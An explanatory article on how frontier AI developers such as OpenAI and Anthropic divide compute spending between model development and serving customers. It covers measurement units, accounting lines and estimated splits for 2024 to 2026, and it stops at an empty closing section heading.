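# How frontier AI developers divide compute spending among training, inference and research

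## What frontier developers spend compute on

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) and some Chinese firms close behind them. Their models run in data centres on specialised chips, mainly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and chips that Google and Amazon design. Compute is the work those chips do. Developers publish little, so many of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who uses it. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in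 the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A developer can use its chips to build the next model or to run a finished one for customers. Its compute split is the share of its compute that goes to each use in a given period. Quoted figures often cover only part of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that people who discuss the cost of training a model usually mean the last training run, which produces the named model. The exploration before that run costs extra. If exploration takes most of the money, a rival who learns from the leader which ideas work could reach the same result for a fraction of the price.

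### From an idea to a customer

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training text would make models better at mathematics. The researcher first uses compute to train small models with and without the change, on a few chips each, and compares them. Most such ideas don't get past these small experiments.

An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers test it again in increasingly large trial runs. These are often called derisking runs, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending. Some large runs never lead to a product. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips but did not release it.

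Developers next use existing models to generate synthetic data, which includes practice problems, worked solutions and other text for the new model to learn from. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and nearly every later step uses it too.

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was pretrained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Post-training follows and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. The model learns partly by imitating good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model according to the scores. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the attempts, so this kind of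 training is largely inference. The final training run is the pretraining and post-training that directly produce a released model. Behemoth was never released, so by this definition it had no final training run and all of its compute counts as experiments.

Developers also test the model as they develop it, evaluating its abilities and looking for bugs and unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps in roughly this order: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the software to test it at scale, catch faults during training, and merge successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

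Once the model is released, the developer spends compute on serving, which is inference for the people and businesses that use the product, whether or not they pay. Unlike the cost of a training run, serving costs continue for as long as people use the model, and they rise with use. The last category is staff use, in which the developer's own engineers run the model to write code and set up the next round of experiments.

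### Development compute and serving compute

These uses fall into two groups. Development compute, which many sources call R&D compute, is everything a developer spends on making models: experiments, trial runs, data generation, final training runs, testing and internal use for research. Serving compute is what it spends on running models for customers. Many sources call this inference compute, but that name is confusing because development also involves a good deal of inference. The two groups differ in the purpose of the output, though the type of calculation can be the same.

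Spending on training is hard to separate from spending on research. Press reports on OpenAI's 2024 costs listed the two separately, but nobody outside the company knows how it distinguished them, so Epoch AI merged them. Anthropic also separates R&D from serving in the prospectus for its 2026 stock-market listing, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

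Compute used to generate training data could be classified as inference or development. Running a model to write practice problems for the next model involves the same type of calculation as running it to answer customers, which is inference. But the practice problems exist only to train a model, so the compute used to write them counts as development. If a customer's conversation later becomes training data, the compute that produced it is best counted as serving, because the developer would have paid for it anyway.

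Staff use of models is the other border case. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents (programs in which a model writes and runs code with little supervision), and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Epoch AI found that this usage was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI values it at API prices, which are what it charges outside customers, so the figures probably exceed what the computing costs the company. When researchers use a model to build its successor, the compute counts as development. A salesperson's use of the same model fits neither definition well, and an accountant could reasonably count it as overhead.

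When another company offers a developer's models to customers, whether that use counts toward the developer's serving compute depends on who pays for the machines. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products on machines that OpenAI does not pay for, so this use falls outside OpenAI's serving compute. That capacity may be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, which is nearly the same activity, but it counts toward Anthropic's serving compute because Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue.

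### Four ways to measure it

Financial accounts and leaks usually give compute spending in dollars. Chip-hours measure how long chips are assigned to a job, so ten chips assigned for three hours make 30 chip-hours. Operations are the additions and multiplications that the chips actually carry out. Power is the electricity, in megawatts or gigawatts, that the hardware can draw. Dollars, chip-hours and operations are totals over a period, while power, as developers report it, describes a fleet on a particular date.

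An old chip does less computation in an hour than a new one, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and its peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI work. To convert other chips, analysts divide the chip's peak 8-bit speed by that figure and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

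A chip's theoretical peak speed can mislead as a measure of serving capacity, because running a model also depends on how quickly chips read their memory and pass data to one another. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that includes both factors. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

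Power figures are also easy to misread. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it, and a company that quotes gigawatts does not always say which it means. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, while Nvidia's later GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. If a developer used 10 megawatts of H100s to serve customers and 10 megawatts of GB200s to train models, its power would be evenly split, but training would account for 64% of its H100-equivalents. The same effect appears in OpenAI's growth. Its power rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, a little under tenfold, while Epoch AI put the rise in H100-equivalents at about 17-fold.

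Comparisons between companies also depend on the measure. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. At the end of that year, its computing capacity was about 75% of OpenAI's measured by power, and 68% measured in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's central estimates. Anthropic's fleet may have grown late in the year, which would raise its year-end capacity far more than its annual spending. Its chips may also have been cheaper, since many came from Amazon and Google. The power figure may be biased, because it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor.

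### Utilisation, and an example with 100 chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job uses. For pretraining at two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35%. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another, which suggests that outsiders can estimate utilisation only roughly.

Inference uses a small share of the chips' peak computing speed because reading from memory slows it down. To produce a token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, the chips must read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model running on 20 H100 chips. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds and the reading takes about 27 milliseconds, so the chips reach 0.2% of their peak. Operators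 recover much of the loss by processing many requests together, so that the chips read the parameters once for all of them. Experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. In a final training run, engineers work hard to keep every chip busy.

A hypothetical developer rents 100 identical chips for a 30-day month. It assigns 40 to experiments, 20 to a final training run and 40 to serving. Each serving chip costs $3 an hour under an older contract, and each of the others costs $2 an hour.

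| Use | Chips | Share of chip-hours | Utilisation | Share of operations | Price per chip-hour | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 40 | 40% | 15% | 37.5% | $2 | 33% |
| Final training run | 20 | 20% | 30% | 37.5% | $2 | 17% |
| Serving | 40 | 40% | 10% | 25% | $3 | 50% |

Multiplying chips by utilisation gives the shares of operations, which are 6, 6 and 4 out of 16. Development accounts for 50% of this developer's spending, 60% of its chip-hours and 75% of its operations. The chips are identical, so a split by rated power matches the one by chip-hours. Within development, the final run accounts for a third of the spending and half of the operations. All of these figures are correct, but they could look contradictory to a reader who saw them in separate articles.

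Analysts often have to travel the other way, from operations to dollars. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. If the invented chips have a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, the final run performs about 1.5 × 10²² operations in the month, and the formula gives 14,400 chip-hours and $28,800. The experiments cost $57,600 for the same number of operations because they run at half the utilisation. An outsider who guessed 15% utilisation for the final run would estimate twice its true cost.

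### Renting and owning

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 also from SpaceX, according to its prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google and Meta mostly own their chips, but their AI laboratories get only some of them. The industry usually calls renting "buying" or "selling" cloud compute, so a developer reported to have bought capacity may not own any of the hardware.

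The rental price of compute covers the chip, server, building, electricity and cloud company's profit, spread over the life of the contract. Epoch AI estimates a typical price of around $2 per H100-hour. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin, and Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of computing costs it less than $1. A dollar of Google's compute spending may therefore buy twice as much computing as a dollar of OpenAI's.

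A company that buys chips pays for them upfront but uses them for years, so accountants spread the cost over the equipment's expected life as depreciation. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis took about $6 billion of capital spending in 2024. Over six years that is $1 billion a year, but because the site opened only in September, Epoch AI estimates that xAI may have booked only about $300 million for 2024. Any of these three figures could be reported as the cost of Colossus. Since May 2026 Anthropic has rented all of the first Colossus site and part of the second for $1.25 billion a month, so some of the same chips now also appear in its accounts as rent. Comparing an owner with a tenant requires either converting the purchase into a yearly cost and adding power, buildings and staff, or counting H100-equivalents instead of money. The price of the chips alone would understate the cost, since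 servers, networks and buildings add a good deal to it.

Developers that own data centres have begun to rent computing too. Meta signed several large cloud contracts in late 2025, and Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. Anthropic is moving from renting towards ownership with its Anthropic Direct programme, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. Little of this appears as capital spending. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

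## How to work out a developer's compute split

To work out a split, an analyst first chooses a period and decides what counts as the developer's compute. The analyst then finds the total, divides it between serving and development, checks the total against the chips the developer could have been running, and gives the answer as a range.

### Period and scope

The choice of period matters because compute bills grow so fast. Anthropic's bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Downing, and $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. A split for the first half therefore covers less than half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first nine months of the year.

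The analyst also has to know which business a figure covers. The AI segment in SpaceX's accounts includes the social network X as well as SpaceXAI. The segment's cost of revenue was about $1.7 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI presumes that most of it went on running X. If so, treating the whole figure as the cost of serving SpaceXAI's models would greatly overstate that cost. Google and Meta pose the same problem on a larger scale, since their chips also run advertising and recommendation systems.

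### Where compute appears in the accounts

Anthropic reports a single expense for "compute and infrastructure", which gives the total directly. This expense was 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It includes development, so the remaining 42% is not the gross margin. Most companies sort their costs by purpose, which spreads compute over several lines and mixes it with salaries.

For example, Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the main lines of OpenAI's audited statements, which the Financial Times verified. The statements also list what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

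| Line in OpenAI's 2025 accounts | Total ($ billion) | Paid to Microsoft ($ billion) | Compute it may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | Serving paying customers, perhaps some free users |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | Experiments, training, data generation |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | Perhaps serving free users |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | Little, perhaps some staff use |

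Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing the product, so for an AI developer it is mostly serving compute. Where only the gross margin is public, analysts estimate cost of revenue by multiplying revenue by one minus the margin. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) used OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33% to estimate a cost of revenue of $8.8 billion. The audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, which gives a margin of 43%, so the reported margin and the audited figure probably cover different costs.

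Outsiders disagree about where OpenAI books the compute for free users. Sevilla and colleagues place it in sales and marketing. Press reports put OpenAI's marketing costs at $300 million for all of 2024 and $2 billion for the first half of 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues infer that the later figure includes free users' compute because the free product is OpenAI's main form of advertising. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, puts the cost of free use at about $2.9 billion and counts it when calculating the 33% gross margin, which would make it part of cost of revenue.

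The audited figures give some support to the marketing theory. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion for paying users and $4 billion for free ones. That exceeds its total cost of revenue, so if the report is right, OpenAI must have recorded some of the compute under another expense. Leaked quarterly figures for 2024 also support the theory. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, from Where's Your Ed At, puts inference spending in the middle two quarters at $1.75 billion, two thirds of the $2.65 billion cost of revenue for the full year.

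The marketing line doesn't seem to include all of the free users' compute, though. Microsoft received $17.2 billion from OpenAI in 2025, probably including its share of OpenAI's revenue. At the reported rate of 20%, that share is $2.6 billion, which leaves $14.6 billion for computing. OpenAI's whole cloud bill was reportedly $16.3 billion, so other cloud companies received about $1.7 billion. Even if OpenAI booked all of that as marketing, along with the $0.5 billion from Microsoft, the line would include only $2.2 billion of compute, a little over half of the $4 billion. Marketing most likely includes part of the free users' compute, so an analyst should calculate the split with and without it.

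Revenue shares are easy to mistake for compute spending because they go to the same cloud companies. They are a cut of sales and buy no chip time, so they should be subtracted from the compute total. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic lists its cloud partners' share under sales and marketing. The sales and marketing line may therefore include serving compute at OpenAI and sales commissions at Anthropic.

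A figure for cash spending leaves out any computing that a developer gets with credits from an investor. Microsoft, for example, invested compute as well as money in OpenAI. An expense line should include this computing once the developer uses it.

For a company that owns its chips, an analyst may have to add up several expense lines to find one year's compute spending. SpaceX's depreciation on GPUs rose by $1.67 billion in 2025. Its "infrastructure and cloud computing" expense rose by $1.44 billion in research and $0.41 billion in cost of revenue. Epoch AI thinks those two amounts combine cloud rent with depreciation on networks and buildings. All three figures are increases over 2024, so they don't give the total for 2025.

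The total value of a long contract also shouldn't be counted as one year's spending. The $567 billion that Anthropic may spend on compute, according to Forlini, covers many years. Anthropic has also agreed to lease $63 billion of Broadcom chips, but deliveries start in 2027, so the lease adds nothing to the compute Anthropic used in 2026.

### Models that cloud partners serve

Compute spending as a percentage of revenue is not comparable between Anthropic and OpenAI, because their figures treat sales through cloud partners differently. Epoch AI counts the machines that cloud partners use to serve a developer's models only if the developer pays for them, so its estimates include these machines for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Anthropic records as revenue the full amount that customers pay through cloud partners, while OpenAI records only the part it keeps, according to Sacra, which researches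 private companies. Before 2026 OpenAI kept 20% of these sales, and since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received nothing from them. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that applying its own accounting rules to Anthropic would cut Anthropic's annual revenue rate from $30 billion to about $22 billion.

A developer may earn money from partner-hosted compute, which is a reason to count it even when the partner pays for it. But the developer earns less from it than from its own products and may be unable to move those chips to research. It makes sense to leave them out when estimating how a developer divides the chips it controls. An estimate of how much compute goes into serving its models should include them.

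Epoch AI estimates that counting the compute partners use to serve the two companies' models changes the companies' compute totals by around 10% to 25%, with OpenAI at the top of that range. All of the extra compute is used for serving, so including it also lowers development's share. If a developer used 50 chips for development and 50 for serving, and a partner served its models on 25 more, counting the partner's chips would reduce the development share from 50% to 40%.

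Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's sales through cloud partners from the $360 million that those partners reportedly received in 2025. It assumes that the partners take half of the gross margin on these sales and that the margin is between 40% and 80%, so they keep 20% to 40% of the revenue. That puts the sales at $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, which implies that these sales accounted for about 10% of Anthropic's compute. But its own breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending uses a gross margin of 40%, which would put the sales at $1.8 billion and their share of compute at about 16%.

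### Checking the total against physical capacity

The total can be wrong even when every cost is in the right category, so it helps to estimate the fleet from separate evidence. Epoch AI starts with OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, which was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later.

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts is IT power, the most the computing equipment can draw. If the figure also covers cooling and other building loads, it has to be divided by 1.1 to 1.7 to get IT power. Epoch AI also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way and for errors in OpenAI's number. Its central estimate is 1,950 megawatts.

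The next step is to estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had recently been selling. Epoch AI allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and its use. Nvidia began selling its more efficient Blackwell generation around the end of 2024, so a longer delay means that fewer Blackwells were running by the end of 2025.

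It then divides the power for each type of chip by the power one chip needs. An H100 needs roughly 1,450 watts, which is its 1,275-watt share of its server's power plus about 14% for other computing equipment. Finally, it converts the count of each type to H100-equivalents and adds them up.

A shorter calculation comes close to the full model's result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 148 chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for every 100 Blackwells. Those 248 chips need 0.424 megawatts and count as 401 H100-equivalents, or about 945 per megawatt. At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would power 1.84 million H100-equivalents. The full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Its estimate is lower partly because it includes some even older A100 chips, which do less computation per watt.

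Epoch AI also estimated the fleet from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It converted the yearly totals into a spending rate at the end of 2025, then divided that rate by the hourly price of a chip. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The central estimates from the two methods are 6% apart, which is good evidence for the size of the fleet but doesn't show how OpenAI divided it.

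The two estimates match less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100-equivalents (297,000 to 773,000) based on spending and 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) based on power. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for particular dates. An estimate based on spending also depends on the price of compute, which varies a lot between contracts. About half of Anthropic's bill in the third quarter of 2026 was for short-term compute, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than its long-term supply.

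For companies that own chips, Epoch AI starts with the chips they have bought and subtracts those not yet running. It estimates that about 69% of the AI computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025 was running. The cloud company CoreWeave has said that installing chips took it about three months, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

### Stating the uncertainty

Epoch AI produces its intervals by simulation. A program picks a plausible value for each uncertain input, calculates the size of the fleet, and repeats this many times. The interval contains 90% of the results. This range is for the size of the fleet, and a split needs a separate range, which depends more on how the analyst classifies the spending. Suppose a developer spent $10 billion, with $4 billion clearly going to serving, $4 billion clearly going to development, and $2 billion that could be either. The development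 share is then between 40% and 60%, even if the analyst knows the total exactly.

The source of each number belongs next to the range. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats OpenAI's audited statement "as reported, not filed", which is sensible because the statement became public through a leak. Filings can change too, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that its information is incomplete and may change.

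### Common errors

People often quote forecasts as results. Readers can spot a forecast by checking whether its source dates from before the end of the period it describes. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and its later filing implies about $5.6 billion. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending relies on company projections from December 2025, which Anthropic labelled "optimistic". OpenAI's $50 billion figure for 2026 is also a plan.

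A total that mixes chip purchases with rental bills usually looks too high for the number of chips, because buying a chip costs more upfront than renting one for a year. Renting an H100-equivalent at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year. xAI's capital spending on Colossus in 2024 was $6 billion, or about $36,000 for each of the roughly 167,000 H100-equivalents running there at the end of the year.

Using a research budget that includes salaries to estimate compute spending overstates the share that goes to development. OpenAI's research and development expense of $19.2 billion was more than its entire cloud bill, so it can't all have been compute. Dividing that expense by the total of research and development expense and cost of revenue gives a development share of 72%, whereas Epoch AI puts development at about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

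Comparing a year's total with a year-end rate makes chips look too cheap. If OpenAI had run 1.74 million H100-equivalents throughout 2025, its $16.3 billion would have paid only $1.07 an hour for each, about half the usual price. The fleet was much smaller for most of the year. If spending grows steadily by a factor g each year, this formula gives the rate at the end of the year:

year-end rate = year's total × ln(g) ÷ (1 − 1/g)

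If spending grows steadily and triples each year, a yearly total of $16.3 billion implies an annualized rate of about $27 billion at year-end, enough for 1.5 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour. Growth is rarely that steady, so the year-end rate can vary widely for the same total. For Anthropic, which spent $2.5 billion in 2024, Epoch AI considered year-end rates from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, depending on when in 2025 the growth came.

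Readers can also make the reverse mistake of treating an annualised figure as the year's total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion annualised, which is four times the quarter's spending. Anthropic had spent $18.8 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend about $21 billion in the last quarter to reach $40 billion for the year.

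## OpenAI's split between development and serving

OpenAI doesn't publish its compute split. According to reported figures, development took about 74% of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and its plans for 2026 imply about 64%. The share probably fell in 2025, but by less than these figures suggest, because the 2024 and 2025 figures come from different sources and may not cover the same things.

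| Year | Compute ($ billion) | Development share | What the figures rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.8 | 74% | Investor documents from September 2024, plus an assumption by Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 16.3 | About 50% | Press reports and Epoch AI's estimates |
| 2026 | 50 | 64% | Testimony for the total, a leaked plan for training |

### 2024

The Information and The New York Times reported on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had amortised the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion is only one year's share.

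Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule. If $1 billion was half of the cost, OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of development compute out of a total of $6.8 billion, or 74%.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real write-off schedule, and a longer one would mean a larger original cost. Epoch AI's calculation also treats the whole $1 billion as a charge for research done in 2024, but OpenAI may still have been writing off research from earlier years. If its research spending tripled each year and was written off over two years, the $1 billion would consist of half of 2024's spending and half of 2023's. Research spending in 2024 would then be $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion. The table gives development compute and its share of the total under both assumptions.

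| Schedule | Charge covers only 2024 research | Charge includes earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $4.0 billion (69%) | $4.0 billion (69%) |
| 2 years | $5.0 billion (74%) | $4.5 billion (71%) |
| 3 years | $6.0 billion (77%) | $5.1 billion (74%) |
| 5 years | $8.0 billion (82%) | $6.3 billion (78%) |

The 82% is too high. OpenAI's audited research and development expense for 2024, which includes salaries, was $7.81 billion according to Zitron, so development compute can't have been $8 billion. Under US accounting rules, companies generally book research costs immediately, so amortisation shouldn't have reduced the audited figure. The size of OpenAI's fleet weakly supports a short schedule. Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet at the end of 2024 is about a third higher when based on spending than when based on power, and a total of $5.8 billion instead of $6.8 billion would close roughly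 a third of that gap.

The schedule therefore changes the development share by less than ten percentage points. The serving figure matters more. Epoch AI thinks $1.8 billion is plausible because OpenAI, with revenue of about $3.7 billion, would then have had a margin of about 50% on inference. But the documents included a forecast for the last quarter of the year, and every later figure for serving is higher.

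| Source for 2024 serving | Serving ($ billion) | Share if development was $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Investor documents, September 2024 | 1.8 | 74% |
| Later report of "inference compute and hosting" | 2.4 | 68% |
| Audited cost of revenue | 2.65 | 65% |
| Leaked quarterly inference figures, extended to a full year | 3.5 | 59% |

The $2.4 billion figure is from The Information, as cited by Sevilla and colleagues. The audited cost of revenue may include costs other than compute and may leave out the cost of serving some free users. The last row doubles the $1.75 billion that Where's Your Ed At gives for the middle two quarters of 2024. Those figures use accrual accounting, so they reflect the cost of running models in those quarters rather than late payments for earlier work. If they are right, the investor documents understated serving costs by almost half. A development share of 60% to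 75% covers most of these possibilities.

### 2025

OpenAI's reported cloud bill grew 2.4-fold in 2025, to $16.3 billion, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Sevilla and colleagues put development compute at $8.3 billion. That leaves $8 billion, which matches press reports that inference cost a little over $8 billion. Epoch AI describes this as a roughly even split. Sevilla and colleagues also derive an inference cost of $8.8 billion from OpenAI's gross margin, which would make development 49% of the combined total.

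Sevilla and colleagues published these estimates in January 2026 and raised the inference figure in March after receiving new information. The article still assigns 40% of staff pay to running models, "matching the fraction of compute that goes to inference", although that fraction is about half in the revised figures. Development's share was probably closer to 60% in the first version.

Inference for free users makes a large difference to the 2025 split. Counting only the $4.5 billion of inference for paying users would make development's share 65%.

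### The audited accounts

In June 2026 Zitron published leaked figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, of which $19.18 billion was research and development. The widely quoted net loss of $38.5 billion has little to do with computing, because most of it came from revaluing investors' stakes. Research and development spending was more than twice the $8.3 billion spent on development compute. Sevilla and colleagues, who estimated OpenAI's research and development costs five months before the leak, list what else that spending includes.

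| Part of research and development, 2025 | Estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| AI compute | 8.3 |
| Other computing, such as networking | 0.6 |
| Staff pay, including stock | 4.6 |
| Data, including human experts and practice tasks for models | 1.0 |
| Offices and administration | 0.4 |
| Total | 14.9 |

Most of the staff cost is stock. OpenAI awarded employees about $6 billion in stock in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues assign 60% of that to research.

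Their total is $4.3 billion below the audited figure. Stock pay could explain some of the gap, since assigning all of it to research would add $2.4 billion. They also leave out acquisitions, some of which may count as research. So $19 billion of research and development spending is compatible with about $8 billion of development compute.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are harder to reconcile with it. Of the $19.18 billion, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes this most likely paid for training models. That is $1.7 billion more than the two computing items in the table combined, even before adding any research compute that OpenAI rented from other companies. If all of it was development compute, development took at least 65% of the $16.3 billion cloud bill, leaving at most $5.7 billion for serving, well short of the reported $8 billion.

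The two reports may define inference differently. A press report could count generating training data as inference, while OpenAI's accountants record it as research. Generating training data is part of development, so in that case the accounts would be more accurate and the development share would be above 60%.

The $16.3 billion may also be too low. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times's report, lists Microsoft computing credits among OpenAI's non-cash costs. OpenAI's operating loss was $20.9 billion, or $8 billion without stock pay, these credits and other non-cash items. Stock pay accounts for about $6 billion of the difference, so the credits could be worth several billion dollars. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. A cloud bill based on cash payments could miss some of this computing. If development cost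 $10.6 billion and serving $8 billion, the total would be $18.6 billion and development's share 57%.

A range of 50% to 65% for 2025 is therefore a safer estimate than an even split. Epoch AI's figure is at the bottom of that range.

### How far the share fell

On the headline figures, development's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell by more than 20 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, because spending on serving more than quadrupled while spending on development rose by two thirds, from $5 billion to $8.3 billion. If the yearly shares also applied to OpenAI's year-end fleets, the chips available for development grew faster than the spending, with about three times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2024.

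Some of the rise in serving costs came from higher prices. In 2025, demand for ChatGPT and OpenAI's API exceeded the company's expectations, so it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, against a target of 46%. If the expensive capacity went mostly to serving, development's share of chip-hours fell less than its share of spending.

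The comparison may also count free users' compute in 2025 but not in 2024. OpenAI's audited marketing costs for 2024 were $1.11 billion. Press reports had put them at $300 million, a figure that Sevilla and colleagues think left out free users' compute. If that compute accounts for the whole $0.8 billion difference and is also missing from the $1.8 billion inference figure, serving cost $2.6 billion in 2024, and development's share fell from 66% that year to about 51% in 2025. If free users are left out of both years, the share still fell, from 74% to 65%.

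The audited accounts show a smaller change. Research and development fell from 75% of combined research and development and cost of revenue in 2024 to 72% in 2025. Both lines include salaries, and research pay may have risen fast enough to hide a fall in development's share of compute. But if the payments to Microsoft measure development compute better than Epoch AI's estimate does, that share may barely have changed.

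These figures exclude the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks these cost Microsoft less in 2024 than OpenAI spent on its own inference. If Microsoft had spent as much as OpenAI, another $1.8 billion, the 2024 development share would drop from 74% to 58%. For 2025, Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's machines would add a quarter to OpenAI's fleet, which would lower the share from about 50% to 40%. The share falls from 2024 to 2025 whether or not Microsoft's machines are counted, but comparing 74% with 40% would greatly overstate the change because only the second figure includes them.

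### The plan for 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year. Quartz reports that it spent about $30 million in 2017. His testimony is better evidence than an anonymous leak, but reports of it don't divide the $50 billion between development and serving.

Internal OpenAI forecasts, obtained by The Information and described by The Decoder, come closest to showing the split between development and serving. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. If that is part of Brockman's $50 billion, training accounts for 64% of it. Development's share could be higher, because the $32 billion may exclude research compute, which OpenAI's 2024 documents listed separately from training.

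OpenAI forecast $30 billion of revenue in 2026 and gross margins of 52% to 67% in the coming years. At a 52% margin, its cost of revenue would be $14.4 billion. Adding the $32 billion for training gives $46.4 billion, and free users or research could account for the remaining $3.6 billion of the $50 billion. The two sources are therefore roughly consistent, although they may use different definitions.

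OpenAI's plans change quickly, however. A few months earlier, it had expected to spend $19 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder (2025). In the same forecast, OpenAI expected to spend just over $9 billion on training in 2025, about $2 billion more than it had previously budgeted. The $9 billion figure is fairly close to Epoch AI's later estimate of $8.3 billion, but OpenAI made the forecast late in 2025, when it already knew much of what it had spent.

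### Results for the first three quarters of 2026

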